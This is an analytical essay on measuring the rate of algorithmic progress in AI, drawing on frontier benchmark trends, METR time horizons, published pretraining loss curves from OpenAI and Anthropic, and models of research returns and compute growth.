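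A developer on a fixed budget would provide a clearer test. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models developers who benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms but never increase their spending. It shows that their gap to the frontier can appear to close on a bounded measure, such as a percentage score, only because both scores approach 100. The gap keeps growing on a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute.

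Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year while a fixed budget buys 1.49 times more compute each year, the follower's lag lengthens each year by about eight months in the slow case, five and a half in the eight-month case and under four in the tenfold case. The lags of the flagship open-weight models have not lengthened like this since 2024, which suggests that their developers' compute has grown almost as fast as the leaders', or that the developers have relied increasingly on distillation.

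## Charts of the most capable models over time

The best-known charts of AI progress show the score of the best model available at each date, whatever it cost to train. In the slow case these charts would still rise, but a third to a half less steeply than they do now. No such slowdown had appeared by late 2026. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and METR's task time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

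### How the two charts are built

The ECI builds on the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* but uses larger numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. To draw the frontier, Epoch AI takes every model that had the highest score when it came out, then fits one straight line to the 13 reasoning models among them and another to the 10 earlier models without reasoning. Scores at the frontier are typically uncertain by two or three points in either direction, or about two months of progress at the current rate.

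METR starts from human working time. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and then fits a curve, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The curve has the form

P(success) = σ(β × (log H − log t))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. A model succeeds half the time on tasks of length H. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 56 minutes in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached almost five hours that November, with an interval from under two hours to about twenty. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

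The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human timings, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error in the timings could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts a line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, since the long tasks would then be harder than their timings suggest. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

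A tenfold increase in time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through this easier range roughly from 2023 to late 2024, but their horizon grew more slowly then than it did afterward. It doubled about every eight months between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a 30-minute horizon, and about every four months from there to Claude Opus 4.5. The easier range therefore does not explain the acceleration, and correcting for it makes the acceleration look larger.

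Neither chart isolates algorithmic progress, because scores also rise when developers use more training compute or when a model uses more compute per answer. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, but the Pro version, which uses more compute per answer, scores 3 points higher on the ECI. That gap equals two and a half months of progress at the current trend. Both charts also favor tasks that developers train for, especially programming.

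### Deriving the slope

Suppose that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. The yearly rise is then

slope = k × (g + a)

where k is the number of points that tenfold more compute buys, g is the growth of training compute and a is algorithmic progress, both in orders of magnitude a year. With g at 0.70, g + a is about 0.8 in the slow case, 1.15 in the eight-month case and 1.70 in the tenfold case.

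How far the slope would fall depends on the rate of algorithmic progress behind the present trend. In the next table, we assume that one of the faster cases holds today and that algorithmic progress then drops to the slow rate while training compute keeps growing as before. For the last column, we treat the logarithm of the time horizon the same way as the ECI.

| Rate today | Value of tenfold compute (k) | Fall in slope | ECI points a year afterwards | Time horizon doubles every |
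|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-month | 12 points | 31 to 33% | 9.4 to 9.7 | 5.2 to 5.4 months |
| Tenfold | 8 points | 53 to 54% | 6.4 to 6.6 | 7.7 to 7.9 months |

The time horizon's doubling time is 3.6 months, the same as the halving time in the tenfold case, but only by coincidence. The horizon's doubling time reflects both training compute and algorithms, and nobody has shown that doubling effective compute doubles the length of task a model can do.

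The formula assumes that k is constant, but k might change as benchmarks get harder or as developers move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The formula also leaves out compute used to generate answers, and it can't be used to distinguish a fall in a from a fall in g. For example, if algorithmic progress stayed at the eight-month rate and training compute grew only 2.2-fold a year, the ECI's rise would slow by as much as in the first row.

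If the slow case were already true, the current trend of 14 points a year would require tenfold more compute to be worth about 18 points. Epoch AI's scores for Meta's Llama models suggest it is worth less. Llama 2-70B scores 15 points higher than Llama 2-7B, which has a tenth as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of text. In the Llama 3.1 series, the gap between the smallest and largest models works out to only 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If tenfold more compute is worth 15 points, the current trend implies that efficiency improves 1.7-fold a year, and if it is worth 8 points, 11-fold. Both rates are faster than the slow case, but they are too far apart for the frontier chart to show much more than that.

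A slowdown would also take time to show in the chart. Epoch AI surrounds its trend line with a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90 percent of the time. If the slope had fallen to 6.5 points a year in June 2026, the frontier would have dropped below this band after about six months. If the slope had fallen to 9.5 points, the drop would have taken ten or eleven months, and one unusually good model could have delayed it further.

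### The break at reasoning models

The slope of 14 points a year dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The line for models without reasoning rises by only 6 points a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, found a smaller difference, with slopes of 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it. Its 90 percent interval for the speedup ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The slower rates in the two analyses differ mainly because the lines start at different points. The earlier line starts in December 2021. The newer one starts with GPT-4, which was about 3 points above that line and which no model clearly beat for a year, and starting at a high point makes a line flatter.

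That analysis put the break in April 2024, with an interval that ends in August, a few weeks before the first reasoning model came out. Something else may have started the acceleration, or the method may have placed the break too early. It required the two fitted lines to meet, so if capability jumped in September, the fit would have to bend some months earlier.

The newer lines do not have to meet, and the gap between them roughly measures the jump. In mid-September 2024 the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other one, about nine months of progress at the old rate. By the end of February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its last major model without reasoning, the gap was 8.3 points. This agrees fairly well with Anson Ho and Arden Berg's estimate that reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or 8 to 12 points with the values of k in the table.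 But the tests behind their estimate favor reasoning models, so the gain across all tasks is probably smaller.

The acceleration may be narrower than it appears in the index. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a report from April 2026, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. The first three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, which makes these fields easy to train on with reinforcement learning. The WeirdML result is weak evidence, though, because the scores cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

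### Did progress speed up again in late 2025?

The most recent dispute is about how fast Anthropic is improving its models. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

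The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the speedup is 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference: the scores of older Anthropic models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that the two indexes also differ in content, with more coding and agent tasks in AECI and more mathematics in Epoch AI's ECI.

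Outsiders cannot check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The remaining evidence is a chart with few models on it, which others have read differently. A LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, fits the data quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. On this reading, part of the apparent doubling is a one-time gain from starting to train a bigger kind of model. Anthropic's figures from April 2026 also suggest this. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1 point above it.

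Even the lower figure is hard to fit with the slow case. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if the pace of total progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If algorithmic progress at Anthropic was instead slow both before and after October 2025, faster compute growth would have to explain the steeper slope. Assuming compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would have to grow about 16-fold a year to make the slope 1.63 times as steep, and about 25-fold to make it 1.9 times as steep. Training a new and larger class of model could cause one step of that size, but it is hard to see how a developer would sustain that growth.

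Epoch AI's public scores give only weak support for a general acceleration. The record rose by 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by 18 points a year from then until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The later rate is 1.4 times as fast, which matches METR's figure for all developers. But no model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, and including those two months lowers the later rate to 14 points a year. Records have been three months apart before, so the pause does not show a slowdown either.

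### One speedup per laboratory

OpenAI and Anthropic may instead have each sped up once, about a year apart, with no second general acceleration. As a rough test, the table gives the average rise in Epoch AI's scores between pairs of models from the same company, excluding OpenAI's Pro versions.

| Developer | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 |
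| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024) | o3 (April 2025) | 26 |
| OpenAI | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

OpenAI's scores fit this idea well. They rose 18 points in the eight months when it introduced reasoning models, and its standard models have since improved at a steady and much lower rate. The fit is weaker if the Pro versions are included, because OpenAI's best score then rises at 7 points a year from April to October 2025 and at 21 points a year over the following six months.

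Anthropic's later speedup also appears in the table, but its size depends on which model the line ends at. Fable 5 scored almost 5 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which came out twelve days earlier, and a line that ends at Opus 4.8 rises by only 16 points a year. However, Claude Opus 5 had nearly matched Fable 5's score by late July. The Opus series alone rose at 17 or 18 points a year from November 2025, compared with Anthropic's earlier 13, so the speedup did not come only from the release of one large model. The table cannot show whether the faster pace will last, because it has so few models and each score has an error of two or three points.

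If each company had one speedup, the combined frontier would not show it. OpenAI held nearly all the records from late 2024 until Anthropic took the lead in June 2026. A jump by one company followed by a jump by another can look like a straight line with a slope of 14, even though neither company improved steadily at that rate.

### When a one-time gain runs out

Reinforcement learning is a likely source of such a gain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as for pretraining, and that xAI used somewhere between 10 and 100 percent for Grok 4. Increasing reinforcement learning from 10 to 100 percent of pretraining compute multiplies it by ten but less than doubles total training compute. Once the two are equal, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

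Suppose that the move to reasoning adds 9 points in total, spread evenly over two years, or 4.5 points a year. If everything else adds 9.5 points a year, the frontier rises by 14 points a year for two years and by 9.5 points a year after that. The frontier would also end up rising by 9.5 points a year if algorithmic progress fell permanently from the eight-month rate to the slow one.

The interpretation of the drop again depends on k, the number of points that tenfold more compute is worth. If k is 12, a slope of 9.5 means that efficiency is improving only about 1.2-fold a year, and the slow case would hold for everything except the move to reasoning. If k is 8, efficiency is still improving about threefold a year, and progress has only slowed from roughly tenfold a year back to a halving time of eight months. The frontier follows the same line in both cases, so it can't show on its own which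 is true.

The time horizon could mislead in the same way. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Two years of doubling every 3.6 months lengthens the horizon about 100-fold, compared with 11-fold at the old rate. If growth then returned to the old rate, the doubling time would nearly double, which would look like a severe slowdown on a chart. But models could still do tasks nine times as long as the old trend predicted, and would stay almost two years ahead of it.

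A return to the old slope is weak evidence of a lasting change in algorithmic progress. The long-run average includes both large one-time gains, such as the Transformer, and the slower periods between them. The compute-halving time would lengthen to three to four years only if the next such gain were late or small, and a few flat quarters after the current gain ends could not establish that.

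## Pretraining loss curves published by developers

Benchmark scores reflect both pretraining and everything developers do to a model afterwards, while pretraining loss measures pretraining alone. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and on December 4 Anthropic published the losses of its Claude models since 2023. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, and Anthropic's fell somewhat faster. Neither curve shows how much compute each model took, so a halving time can't be calculated from them.

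### Recovering the efficiency gain

The loss depends on the probability a model assigns to the text that actually comes next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text.

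Loss falls when a developer uses more compute, and it also falls when the training recipe improves. A simple power law covers both:

L = L0 + a(AC)^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the recipe relative to a reference recipe. L0 is the floor, the loss that remains however good the model is, and a and b are constants. To find the constants, a developer trains the reference recipe at several sizes, with A equal to 1, and fits a curve. For any later model with known compute, the efficiency is then

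A = (1/C) × (a / (L − L0))^(1/b).

Suppose the floor is 0.5 and b is 0.1, close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for small Transformers. Last year's recipe reached a loss of 0.90 with 10^25 FLOP, and this year's reached 0.82 with 3 × 10^25. The distance to the floor shrank from 0.40 to 0.32. The old recipe would have needed (0.40/0.32)^10, or 9.3 times, as much compute to reach 0.82. The new one used 3 times as much, so A is 9.3/3, or 3.1.

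If C is unknown, the same fall in loss fits any of the three cases. The table gives the loss one year later under the same assumptions.

| Case | Compute unchanged | Compute tripled | Compute multiplied by 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Eight-month | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Tenfold | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Raschka welcomed OpenAI's curve but would like to see it replotted with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, because a loss of 0.82 appears in every row.

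Even when compute is known, small errors in the loss change A substantially, because the formula raises the ratio of losses to the tenth power. If the true loss were 0.83 instead of 0.82, A would be 2.3 instead of 3.1. The formula also assumes that the new recipe has the same floor and exponent as the old one. A scale-dependent innovation breaks that assumption and makes A vary with scale.

### OpenAI's curve

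In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's losses to argue that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. The curve covers 13 models tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

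After GPT-4, the curve is nearly flat for almost three years. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure and that the steep fall began with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

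The flat years are consistent with the slow case, but also with OpenAI using better methods to reach the same loss with less compute. For example, a base model that matched GPT-4's loss with a quarter of the compute would be a fourfold efficiency gain and would leave the curve flat.

The steep part is just as hard to interpret. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 in about eleven months, with b at 0.1, implies 74 times more effective compute if the floor is 0.5 and only 5.4 times more if there is no floor. If OpenAI's training compute grew at the usual fivefold a year, it accounts for a factor of 4.4. Better methods then account for a factor of 17 with the 0.5 floor and about 1.2 with no floor, which is the slow case. Text always has some unpredictability, so a floor of zero is too low, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the right value for its code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing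 proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarizes four problems Pachocki sees with the measure, including the unknown floor.

There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and the curve would understate the improvement since GPT-4. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested open models on code, web text and other material and found that the choice of text made little difference to how capability relates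 to loss. That weakens the objection about code but does not rule out a problem with OpenAI's small test set.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 机器之心 lists the values from the charts. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, three successive Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had 0.279, and Claude Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026. The latest released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. Three unreleased models had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

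机器之心 describes a sharp downward turn in Anthropic's loss curve in 2026, but the change is milder than at OpenAI. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. Even this overstates the change, because the earlier models are dated by their release and the last one has not been released.

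Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 cannot be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, because the two companies tested on different text, and some text is far easier to predict. They also use different tokenizers. A tokenizer that splits the same text into half as many tokens doubles the loss per token, even if the model predicts the text equally well. Only the trend within each company is informative, and only if the company keeps its test and units fixed.

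Some of the recent points may also come from a single base model at different stages of pretraining. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses from the two curves that both companies continue to pretrain existing models between releases. If so, the loss would fall because of added compute, with no change in the training recipe.

### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

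On the day Kaplan's article appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a rare figure for training compute, saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some took much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms. According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning. Nesov observes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most", and thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP.

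An upper limit on the training compute of this year's models can't give a rate of progress without a compute figure for older models. Epoch AI's public scores put Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at 143 and Opus 4.8, from about a year later, at about 158. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, that 15-point gain required about 18 times as much effective compute. In the slow case, Opus 4.8 would have needed 14 or 15 times the actual training compute of Opus 4. If Opus 4.8 stayed under 10^26 FLOP, Opus 4 would then have used no more than about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly twice the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. This is low for a leading company's large model, but not impossible. If Opus 4 instead used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Opus 4.8 stayed under the same limit, efficiency improved at least fivefold in that year.

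Kaplan's account is stronger evidence against the slow case. 机器之心 reports that he thinks algorithmic progress has been fast enough in recent years to account for most of the growth in capability. Anthropic's models gained 13 points a year on Epoch AI's index even before their recent speedup. If algorithms supplied only half of that gain, efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year if a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, or 2.3-fold if it adds 18. In the slow case, algorithms would have supplied at most 2 of the 13 points. Kaplan can see compute figures that outsiders can't, so he is unlikely to have misjudged the share by that much.

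Anthropic gains from a reputation for efficiency, and McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But he was also arguing for a lower regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

Compute used outside the training run is the more serious problem. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have partly distilled Opus 4.8 from Mythos 5. If so, some of the gain below 10^26 FLOP would be catch-up progress.

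Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any training run. In the slow case, a developer could not do this for long, because with compute fixed, better methods would add only 1 or 2 points a year to a model's score, while the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year.

### Gains that loss does not show

Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, because developers measure it before that stage begins. The next table lists the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's AECI and the public ECI. The losses and AECI scores are as 机器之心 reports them from Anthropic's charts, and the ECI scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

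| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 17 to 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores about 10 points lower. The public scores rule out Anthropic's index as the cause of these gaps.

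Loss and AECI score are also only loosely connected in more recent Claude models. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the AECI score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011 and the score rose by 4.8 points.

Ivanov estimated how much capability rises when loss stays the same, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A linear fit of the ECI score on the base model's loss and the release date gave a rise of 6.9 points a year at fixed loss, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is about half the pace of the open-weight frontier, so these models would still have gained about half as much if pretraining had stopped improving altogether.

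If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 to 18 points, 6.9 points a year corresponds to an efficiency gain of 2.4 to 3.8 times a year. Part of this gain may come from larger reinforcement learning runs. If reinforcement learning grew from a tenth of pretraining compute to an equal amount over the 18 months, total training compute rose 1.8-fold, which leaves a gain of 1.6 to 2.5 times a year. This is still faster than the slow case. Only the bottom of Ivanov's interval reaches the slow case, and only if tenfold compute adds 18 points. Open developers can also distill from closed models, and Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the closed frontier.

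### How laboratories probably measure their progress

Developers have the compute figures that the published curves lack, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how they probably use those figures. In his invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The scaling curve for the 2025 recipe shows that matching the new model with that recipe would have taken 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of 3.3. Davidson guesses that rumors of tenfold gains a year come from calculations like this.

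The figure is too high for his question, which is whether automated research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of compute. Some of the gain may exist only because the new run was larger. To remove that part, the company would train a model with the 2026 recipe and the 10^25 FLOP it used in 2025. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

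The correction is small because compute only tripled between the two measurements. It would be much larger for a company that kept an old recipe as its reference for years. But Davidson thinks companies probably measure progress every few months, so most scale-dependent methods are in both the old and new recipes and their growing advantage cancels out.

This limits how far scale-dependence can reconcile a high measured gain with slow progress. For a measured gain of 3.3 to shrink to about 1.2 when compute falls to a third, the new recipe's advantage would have to grow almost in proportion to compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that even the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew only about 1.5-fold with each tripling of compute. A correction of that size would leave a gain of 2.2. But Davidson's description of company practice is a guess and all his numbers are illustrative, so the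 argument shows only that a high internal figure would be hard to explain if progress were slow.

Davidson wants companies to publish the data for this comparison. The calculation requires the old recipe's scaling curve, the new model's compute and performance, and the new recipe's performance at the old scale.

### Which data would reveal a slow case first

Plots of loss against compute for successive recipes would show a slowdown earliest. Developers compare recipes on small models long before they train a flagship, so they can repeat the measurement every quarter. In the slow case, a quarter's work improves efficiency by 4 to 6 percent, about the level that Reflection treats as noise. The figure is 30 percent in the eight-month case and 78 percent in the tenfold case. With the floor and exponent used above, the loss at fixed compute falls by 0.002, 0.010 and 0.022 respectively. One poor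 quarter could be chance, since good ideas arrive irregularly, but three or four in a row would be hard to reconcile with an eight-month halving time. A slowdown takes six to eleven months to appear in a frontier benchmark chart, and the chart does not show the cause.

This series would miss progress in reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's loss curve did from 2023 to 2025. A second series, plotting models' capability after all training against total training compute, would include that progress but take longer to build, because the models must be finished first.

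Data on how companies divide their compute would help readers interpret published loss curves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced compute allocation as one of three public metrics, alongside the share of research done by AI and the oversight of AI agents. Allocation figures can show whether a company is moving compute between training and experiments, but readers would still need each model's FLOP count, because a company can double its total compute without making any single run larger.

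Plots of loss against date will become less informative if developers adopt Pachocki's proposed limits. The curve would then flatten by design, while developers accumulated better methods they weren't using, as Larsen and colleagues warn. Kaplan adds that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, because customers don't pay for low loss. Either effect could be mistaken for slow algorithmic progress.

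Companies have commercial reasons to keep compute figures private. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. But the efficiency ratio between two recipes reveals much less than the recipes themselves. Both companies have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could check the runs and publish only the ratio.

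## Research effort, compute growth and reasons to expect slower or faster progress

Finding better methods takes people, chips and, increasingly, AI agents. If those inputs keep growing as they have, a halving time of three to four years would require research to become far less productive. A forecast therefore depends on how much research it takes to improve efficiency and how long research effort can keep growing.

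### Returns to research

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on growth, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. In its simplest form,

growth in efficiency = r × growth in cumulative research effort

where r is the return to research. If r is 1, tripling all the research done so far triples efficiency. If r is 0.5, it multiplies efficiency by only 1.7. When yearly effort grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total grows at the same rate.

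Research effort combines researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI agents, each weighted by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They assume that efficiency tripled each year, while staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold. With r at 1, effort must triple every year for efficiency to triple every year, but it needs to grow only 26 percent a year for a three-year halving time. The table gives the yearly growth in effort that each case needs.

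| Return to research (r) | Slow case | Eight-month case | Tenfold case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 to 1.26 times | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1.6 times | 8 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 2.4 to 3.2 times | about 180 times | 100,000 times |

The slow case needs much slower growth in research effort, a return to that effort (r) about a fifth as large, or some of both. If r is 1, flat research budgets would produce progress close to the slow case. Suppose a third of the budget pays for researchers and the rest for compute. If the budget, staff and pay stay the same but computation per dollar rises by 49 percent a year, effort still grows by about 30 percent a year.

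Nobody has measured r separately from the rate of progress, so the model cannot show that past progress was fast. If efficiency has improved tenfold a year while effort tripled, r is about 2. If compute requirements have halved only every three to four years, r is about 0.2. The model is more useful for working out what would have to change for progress to slow, if it has been fast until now.

The halving time would also change gradually. Suppose r is 1 and effort, after tripling every year, stays at its current yearly level. The next year's work would still more than double the cumulative total, and the halving time would take almost three and a half years to reach three years.

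### Ideas getting harder to find

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a version of the model that splits r into two parts:

yearly improvement ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is efficiency and E is research effort, measured by the compute used for experiments. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much more researchers discover when they run more experiments at once. The return r is λ/β.

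Ideas get harder to find in most fields. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. The historical rate of algorithmic progress in AI already reflects this difficulty, because developers achieved that rate while rapidly increasing their research effort. To reach the slow case while effort keeps tripling, β would have to become about five times as large, or λ would have to fall to about a fifth of its current value.

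Algorithmic progress could slow if researchers ran out of easy improvements. METR has tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human contributors need about $2,500 worth of labor for each 1 percent gain in speed. AI agents find their first improvements more cheaply but stop making much progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People went on finding improvements after that, so the plateau is better evidence that the agents are limited than that no improvements were left to find.

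Progress can also stall when only one part of a system improves. If two necessary steps each use half of the compute, cutting one step's compute to zero only doubles efficiency. Agents that are good at optimizing one step could therefore produce a short spurt of progress and then have little effect.

### Slower growth in compute

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in computing power all at once. They prefer to build in stages and check the returns after each one, and each stage takes longer than the last. Epoch AI estimated in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model.

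| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center and power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and it was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

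This would slow algorithmic progress, but not nearly enough to produce a halving time of three to four years. If spending grows from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years, it grows about 1.5-fold a year, and the computing power it buys grows about 2.3-fold a year because chips also improve. If research effort grew as fast as computing power and r stayed at 1, the halving time would be about ten months.

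The slowdown could also stay hidden for a while. Epoch AI expected that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies moved compute from experiments to training. They have room to do this because only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The best models would keep improving on schedule while researchers had less compute to find the next improvements.

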